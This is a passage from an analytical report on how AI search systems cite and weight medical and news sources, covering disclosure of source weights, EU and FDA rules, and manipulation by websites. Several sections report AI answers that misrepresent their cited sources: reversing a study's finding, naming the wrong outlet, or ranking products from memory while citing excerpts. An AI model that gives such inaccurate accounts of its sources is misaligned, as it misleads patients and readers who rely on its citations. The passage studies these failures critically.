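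Counts by different companies can also look contradictory because they measure different things. Similarweb's *The Most Cited Domains by LLMs* gives Reddit 11.97% of ChatGPT's citations in the United States in January and February 2026. That is a share of all citations, while Semrush counted the share of responses that cited Reddit. If every response has ten citations, and 60% of responses include exactly one from Reddit, Reddit appears in 60% of responses but has only 6% of the citations. Similarweb's list also includes media-amazon.com and squarespace-cdn.com, which mostly serve images.

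The mix of cited sources also depends on the system and on what people ask. Similarweb found that Fandom, which hosts fan encyclopedias about games and films, was the most-cited site in Google's AI Mode. *Navigating the Shift* (Chen, Wang and colleagues) compared sources for 300 questions about consumer electronics. Social media and forums made up 34% of Google's ordinary results, 8% of GPT-4o's citations and 1% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's.

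### A source with more pages

A source can also get the most citations simply because it has more pages to cite. As an invented example, suppose a system searches 10,000 pages about medicines from three sources and gives 1,350 citations.

| | Forum | Compendium | Encyclopedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages | 8,000 | 1,500 | 500 |
| Citations | 800 | 450 | 100 |
| Citation share | 59% | 33% | 7% |
| Citations per page | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
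| Accuracy | 60% | 95% | 90% |

The forum is the least accurate source but has the largest citation share, because it has more than five times as many pages as the compendium. The system is three times as likely to cite a given compendium page as a given forum thread. When each source's share is divided by its number of pages, the sources rank in order of accuracy.

Citations per page can mislead in the other direction, though. A compendium puts everything about lisinopril in one entry, and the system may cite that entry for questions about doses, side effects and interactions. A forum spreads the same subjects over hundreds of threads. The compendium would then have more citations per page even if the system were equally likely to cite either source. Many of a source's pages may also be irrelevant to users' questions.

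Counting questions instead of pages avoids both problems:

citation rate = questions for which the system cited the source / questions for which the source had a relevant page

If the forum had a relevant thread for 900 questions and the system cited it for 180, its citation rate is 20%. If the compendium had a relevant entry for 400 questions and the system cited it for 240, its rate is 60%. The operator of a retrieval system can calculate these rates from its search logs, but an outsider has to estimate which pages were available. For Deda's data, Google's first 100 results would be a reasonable but incomplete list of those pages, since they contained 74% of the links that AI Overviews cited.

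None of the published counts is corrected in this way, so YouTube's first place may partly reflect how many videos it hosts. Even a corrected citation rate would be a poor basis for the system's own weights, because giving a source more weight when the system cites it often would make the system cite it more, which would raise its weight again.

### Whether the cited page supports the claim

Citation counts also include citations that don't support the claims they accompany. SourceCheckup, a 2025 audit of AI answers to medical questions, checked claims against the pages cited for them, and clinicians validated its judgments. According to Aral and colleagues, about 30% of individual claims had no support even in one of the best systems, and nearly half of that system's responses lacked full support. Jacques and colleagues report that 50% to 90% of responses lacked full support across several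 models with web access. Aral and colleagues apply that range to statements instead, which fits less well with the 30% figure.

The unsupported claims were probably concentrated in certain responses. If they had been scattered at random, only 17% (0.7⁵) of responses with five claims would have been fully supported. The actual figure was about half.

Some AI search answers state the opposite of what their source says. Aral and colleagues relay an example from the University of Washington in which Google's AI search said that women who had an abortion were four times as likely to develop an infection. The study it referred to had found the higher risk in women who did not have an abortion. The study was accurate, so a reader would be wrong to blame it for this answer.

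AI answers can misrepresent their sources even when those sources are reliable. Yang describes a study in which Microsoft Copilot, answering questions about Taiwan's 2024 election, relied heavily on professional news outlets but misattributed or badly summarized many of their articles. In a 2025 test of AI search engines that Aral and colleagues cite, the systems named the wrong news source 60% of the time, and xAI's Grok did so 94% of the time. Newer models may do better, but neither study covers them.

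A cited page may also have had little influence on the answer. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o excerpts from web pages and had it rank products, such as the best SUVs. For well-known brands, 16% of the products it ranked did not appear in any excerpt. The researchers then swapped two brands' names throughout the excerpts. If the model had relied on the text, they should have traded places in the ranking. The rankings moved by an average of 2.6 places, barely more than the 2.3 places they moved when the researchers only shuffled the excerpts. The model seems to have ranked familiar brands mostly from memory. If the same happens with familiar drugs, a citation may show only that the system found a page on the subject.

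Unsupported citations make it harder to judge sources from the answers that cite them. Suppose that 70% of claims come from the cited page and the model adds the other 30% from memory, where it is right 80% of the time. Claims that cite a compendium with an accuracy of 95% would then be right this often:

0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 90.5%

For a forum that is 60% accurate, the figure would be 66%. The two sources actually differ by 35 percentage points, but the difference measured from the answers would be only 24.5. To measure a source's reliability, researchers have to grade the page itself.

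### A study that would settle the question

No published study has compared how often AI systems cite medical sources with how accurate clinicians find those sources. The existing methods would be enough to do it:

1. Put several thousand real patient questions to a retrieval system, and record every page it retrieved and every page it cited.
2. Choose 50 sources, including some that the system often retrieves and rarely cites. A sample of only popular sources couldn't show whether unpopular ones are worse.
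3. Draw 60 cited claims at random for each source. If a source has fewer, run more questions on its subject.
4. Have two clinicians grade each claim without knowing the source. They judge whether the page supports the claim, and whether the page's own statement agrees with drug labels and current guidelines. A third clinician settles disagreements.
5. Calculate each source's citation rate from the questions for which it had a relevant page.
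6. Correlate the citation rates with the accuracy of the pages.

This would take 6,000 gradings, fewer than the two neurologists made in the allowlist study by Masanneck and colleagues. With 60 claims per source, the accuracy estimate for a source that is truly 80% accurate would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Fifty sources would be enough to detect a correlation of 0.4 about 80% of the time.

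The researchers should also grade random uncited passages from each source. The system may pick out the best threads on a forum, which would make the forum look more accurate than it is. They should repeat the count after a few months, since a correlation that disappears when the system's operator changes its settings is useless for setting priors.

Even a clear positive correlation between citation rate and accuracy might not help much in judging a new source. If the accuracy of medical sources has a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, a correlation of 0.4 would reduce the uncertainty about a new source's accuracy only to 11 points. Checking 20 of its statements would reduce it to about 7. The correlation would have to be about 0.8 for citation rates to be as informative as those checks.

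## Telling users how sources were weighted

The citations in an AI answer show which pages the system selected, but not how much weight it gave each one or which pages it found but left out. The system's operator could publish this information in advance for all sources or include it with each answer. The amount of detail should depend on the reader, since a few sentences are enough for a patient but an auditor needs the numbers.

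### What an operator can disclose

The most useful public document would be a table of weights with the evidence for each one. In this invented example, every entry concerns drug interactions, and the first two weights come from the beta-binomial estimates described earlier.

| Source | Statements checked | Date of text | Estimated accuracy (95% range) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug compendium | 57 of 60 correct | March 2026 | 0.93 (0.86–0.98) | 2.56 |
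| New clinical website | 6 of 6 correct | June 2026 | 0.88 (0.68–0.98) | 1.95 |
| Health forum | None | – | 0.60, set by hand | 0.41 |

One objection to publishing scores is that a single number looks more certain than it is, which is why the table includes ranges and sample sizes. Without them, 0.93 and 0.88 would look like a clear ranking, although the website's range contains the compendium's entire range. The forum's 0.60, which isn't based on any checks, would look like a measurement. The table should also show which kind of question each weight is for.

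The published weights must be those the system follows. An operator who publishes only the intended weights could mislead readers, so the table should come with the results of a label-swap test.

Operators should also disclose commercial ties to publishers. Columbia Journalism Review's *How ChatGPT misrepresents publisher content* describes a sample of publishers that included some with OpenAI deals, some suing OpenAI and some with no connection to it. A deal doesn't necessarily affect how a system ranks a publisher, but readers can't ask whether it does if they don't know the deal exists. The simplest solution is a column in the table for payments between the operator and each publisher, in either direction.

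The operator can state with each answer whether the system searched. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows*, reports that most of ChatGPT's answers to free, logged-out users were produced without a search. These answers have no source weights, and readers should know that they came from the model's memory. If the system did search, the operator can also disclose which sources disagreed, which ones the system discounted, and why.

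### Two disclosures for the lisinopril question

A version for patients could read:

> This answer follows the official US label for lisinopril, in force since 9 February 2026. A drug compendium and Wikipedia give the same warning, but they may have taken it from the label. This answer disregards a forum post claiming that ibuprofen is fine with any blood-pressure pill, because the label contradicts it and forum posts are less reliable on drug interactions. The answer does not account for your age, kidney function or other medicines. If you are older, take diuretics or have weak kidneys, a pharmacist or doctor should advise you before you take ibuprofen. No source paid to appear here.

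An auditor needs enough detail to repeat the calculation:

| Item | Record |
|---|---|
| Disputed point | Does adding ibuprofen call for precautions? |
| Yes | Label (0.98), compendium (0.95) and Wikipedia (0.90), counted as one source with a weight of 3.89 |
| No | Forum thread (0.60), with a weight of 0.41 |
| Margin | 3.48, or a 97% probability of yes |
| Margin required | 0.69 to recommend a precaution, 4.61 to call one unnecessary |
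| Basis of the priors | Set by hand, with no accuracy study |
| Unknown facts about the patient | Age, kidney function, use of diuretics |
| Versions | Date of each stored page, of the weight table and of the model |
| Also kept | All retrieved passages, including those the model never read |

The required margins assume that when an answer recommends a precaution, being wrong does twice as much harm as being right does good, and that when it rules one out, being wrong does 100 times as much. An auditor who disagrees with those ratios can see from the record that the answer would stay the same unless the first ratio rose above about 32. The line on the priors is the weakest part of the record, and the patient's version omits it. An operator who sets priors by hand should at least avoid giving patients the 97% figure.

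### What OpenAI tells users

OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* explains that when ChatGPT uses another company's search engine, that company's ranking influences the order of the sources in the sidebar, some of which the answer may not cite. A patient who reads this learns that an outside ranking plays a part, but not what raises a source in that ranking. OpenAI also says that it may leave out websites with illegal, harmful or sensitive content. Its examples are explicit material involving minors, exposed personal data and instructions for violence. They don't include inaccurate medical advice, such as a forum post that is wrong about ibuprofen.

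OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth* encourages users to verify important information from reliable sources. Patients could follow this advice more easily if they knew which sources ChatGPT had already discounted. The July 2026 announcement *Launching Health in ChatGPT* says that eligible US users can now connect their medical records, so an answer about ibuprofen might depend on a patient's own kidney tests as well as on published sources. A good disclosure would separate the patient's records from the published sources.

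Without a public record of changes to source weights, outsiders have to infer them from the citations. Southern reports that government health, research and regulator sites rose in ChatGPT's US citation rankings while explainer sites fell. OpenAI may have changed its weights, an outside search engine may have changed its ranking, or the questions may have been different. A dated log of weight changes would help outsiders distinguish between these explanations.

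### EU law

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to state the main parameters of their recommender systems, the software that decides what to show people. This duty does not apply to search engines, according to *DSA decoded 10 algorithmic transparency under the DSA*, a guide from the law firm Freshfields. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* that it had designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" and Reddit a "very large online platform". Article 27 therefore requires Reddit to explain how it recommends posts, but does not require ChatGPT to explain how it chooses which Reddit threads to cite.

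ChatGPT's designation also requires OpenAI to assess and reduce the risks its service poses, including those to users' physical and mental well-being, by January 2027. OpenAI must also undergo a yearly outside audit and give approved researchers access to data. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the risk assessment should cover how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources. These duties could produce a version of the disclosure for auditors, but they don't give patients an explanation of an answer.

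How much of ChatGPT the designation covers is also unsettled. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, writes that it covers the retrieval function but not the chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the decision doesn't appear to separate the two, and that the chat function could count as a "related system" that OpenAI must assess. The difference matters because the model can override the source weights after the search has applied them, and an audit of retrieval alone would miss this.

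A separate law, Regulation 2019/1150, comes closer to requiring public weights. Its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws, requires search engines to publish an up-to-date description, in plain language, of the main parameters that determine ranking and their relative importance. It counts demotion mechanisms as parameters. The regulation defines a search engine as a service that searches, in principle, all websites and returns results "in any format", so a service that returns AI answers with citations can qualify. If source reliability were among the main factors in ChatGPT's ranking, OpenAI would have to say so and describe its relative importance, though it wouldn't have to publish a weight for each source.

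A system that searches only an allowlist or a hospital's own documents doesn't search all websites, so it falls outside this definition. The regulation may therefore not require providers of medical systems with the strictest source policies to describe those policies. The regulation does require search engines to explain how payments from websites affect ranking. This rule doesn't seem to apply when an AI company pays a publisher for its content, because the publisher receives the payment instead of making it.

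The regulation may be repealed. The Commission proposed this in 2025, chiefly because the regulation overlaps with newer laws (BDK Advokati, *P2B Regulation has teeth*). The overlap is incomplete for AI search, since Article 27 of the DSA exempts search engines. The Commission intends to keep its guidelines on ranking, according to its page *Platform business trading practices*, but they aren't binding. The wider package of changes was still in the legislative process on 21 October 2026, when EU governments agreed their position on it (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026).

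### The FDA's guidance

US guidance on software for clinicians asks for more detailed explanations. Under the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software that advises clinicians is exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. One is that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation themselves, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The FDA recommends that developers identify the sources, including the date or version of any guideline, and describe the method, the data and the results of validation studies. The software should also flag missing patient information. Developers should do all this even if the software is proprietary, and should put the most important information first to avoid overloading the reader. The guidance isn't binding, and developers may meet the criterion in other ways.

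One of the FDA's examples of exempt software uses current drug labels to warn clinicians about drug interactions. A retrieval system that answered a doctor's lisinopril question from the label could therefore be exempt too. A system that relied on forum threads would have more difficulty qualifying, because the FDA looks for "well-understood and accepted sources", such as peer-reviewed literature, clinical guidelines and medical textbooks.

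Software that gives the same recommendation to a patient meets the definition of a device, however well it explains the recommendation. Other FDA policies then apply, and under some of them the agency chooses not to enforce the device rules. The guidance classifies patient software and names AI as one of the methods that developers should describe, but its recommendations on explaining sources are for clinicians only. The law firm commentary *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* from Covington (2026) goes a little too far in listing consumer tools and AI among the subjects the guidance does not address.

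Whether a general chatbot counts as a device is less clear, because the definition depends on what the maker intends it for. The FDA says that activity monitors are not devices unless their makers intend or market them for a medical purpose. The maker of a general chatbot could make a similar argument, although connecting the chatbot to medical records would weaken it.

### Whether readers use information about sources

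Yang analyzed 1,534 comparisons in which users chose between two AI answers that both cited news. After adjusting for length and the number of citations, Yang found no significant association between the answer users preferred and either the quality or the political leaning of the cited outlets. Users tended to prefer longer answers.

This test had a limited chance of finding a preference for quality. Roughly 90% or more of the rated news citations went to high-quality outlets, so many pairs of answers would have differed little in source quality. Users also saw no reliability ratings, so the result can't show how they would respond to a disclosure. It does suggest that a company can't count on getting better sources by adjusting its system to please users.

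Disclosing how sources were weighted might also make readers trust all answers more, even wrong ones. Yang describes a 2025 experiment by Li and Aral in which adding citations increased trust in an answer whether or not the citations were valid or relevant. The FDA warns in its guidance of a related problem, automation bias (people's tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestions). Expertise may help, since the 21 expert users in another study Yang describes generally distrusted the forums, blogs and opinion pieces that AI search systems cited.

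An operator should therefore test whether a disclosure helps readers tell right answers from wrong ones. These invented results show why measuring trust alone isn't enough:

| | Accept a right answer | Accept a wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Disclosure A | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| Disclosure B | 80% | 50% | 30 points |

Disclosure A increases trust without improving readers' judgment. Disclosure B leaves trust in right answers unchanged and keeps some readers from trusting wrong ones. If each reader judged one wrong answer, the operator would need about 390 readers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting B's effect.

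### Gaming

Published weights could help websites manipulate a system, but websites already try to do this without them. Jacques and colleagues describe a growing effort to get sites into AI answers, under names such as "answer engine optimization", and warn that commercial incentives can promote sources regardless of their medical credibility. PPC Land's *ChatGPT configuration files reveal sophisticated search ranking mechanism* describes an attempt to infer ChatGPT's ranking from its settings, and suggests that organizations could benefit from optimizing for it early. A specialist's blog post, *ChatGPT Changed How It Picks Sources*, reconstructs the selection process from data stored with conversations, and notes that this data no longer includes a label that helped show which outside company fetched a page. Secrecy makes manipulation harder, but it also favors websites that can pay someone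 to work out the ranking.

Publishing the weighting method helps manipulators more when the weights reward something easy to fake. If a system favors pages labeled as reviewed by a doctor, a site can add the label and change nothing else. If the weights come from clinicians' checks of randomly chosen statements, a site can raise its weight mainly by being right more often. The operator can publish this method but should draw a new sample for each check, so that sites can't correct only the statements they expect clinicians to look at.

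An operator can safely publish its weights if the system counts all threads from one forum as a single source. Otherwise, anyone who knew the weights in the lisinopril example could work out that ten forum threads denying the risk would outweigh the label. Under the single-source rule, posting more threads would not change the result.

A published table of weights would show advertisers which websites are worth buying space on, so operators should rate sponsored pages separately. They should also keep their methods for detecting fake sites confidential. Regulation 2019/1150 similarly lets search engines withhold their algorithms, as well as details that would let someone harm consumers by manipulating results, but they can't use their commercial interests as a reason to withhold the main parameters.

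### Large institutions and political bias

Rating sources can entrench large institutions, because a new clinic's website has no record to rate. In Yang's figures, OpenAI's models gave 67.3% of their news citations to their 20 most-cited outlets, compared with 31.9% for Google's models and 28.5% for Perplexity's. OpenAI's models also had the largest share of citations to high-quality outlets, which suggests a possible tradeoff between spreading citations more widely and citing high-quality sources. A published table would at least let the owner of a small website see that its weight rests on six checked statements, and ask for more checks. The operator could set aside part of its checking budget for such requests.

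Political bias is harder to assess. Right-leaning outlets received between 0.3% and 1.2% of each company's news citations, and left-leaning ones between 14.5% and 26.3%. Yang calls this a pronounced liberal bias, although most citations went to centrist outlets. The leanings are based on which party's voters shared each outlet on Twitter, so they don't measure slant in the reporting. The figures also don't show how much of the gap is due to differences in accuracy.

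Publishing the weights would make a bias easier to prove, but wouldn't remove it. *Algorithmic Search and Recommender Systems in the Digital Services Act* (Budzinski and Karg, 2022) concludes that the DSA's transparency rules prevent neither ideological bias nor distorted competition, and may remain a "paper tiger". To prove a bias, critics could take left- and right-leaning outlets with the same weight, check a random sample of statements from each, and see whether the two groups were equally accurate. The same test would work for large hospitals and small clinics.

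### How much to publish

| | Full table of weights | Weights by source type | Confidential audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the weights | Everyone | Everyone, as averages | Auditors and regulators |
| What it can expose | A wrong weight for a particular source | An unreasonable ranking of types | Faulty evidence, or a model that ignores its weights |
| Risk of gaming | Highest | Lower | Lowest |
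| Main weakness | Too long for most readers | Hides differences within a type | The public must trust the auditor |

Publishing weights by source type is easy to understand but can hide important differences within a type. A single weight for health forums would hide the fact that threads on ALS are far less reliable than those on diabetes. It would also give websites a reason to seek classification as a higher-weighted type.

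Auditors can examine search logs, the statements that clinicians checked, and how the model responds when labels are swapped. A single auditor can still miss things, and Verfassungsblog (2023) argues that giving researchers access adds further scrutiny and provides material for auditors to use.

A medical system could combine all three. In the study by Jacques and colleagues, ten organizations received more than half of ChatGPT's health citations, so a short table of their individual weights would cover much of what patients see. For the thousands of smaller websites, the operator could publish average weights by type and give auditors each site's weight and the evidence for it. The auditors should publish their conclusions, including how often the answers followed the weights.
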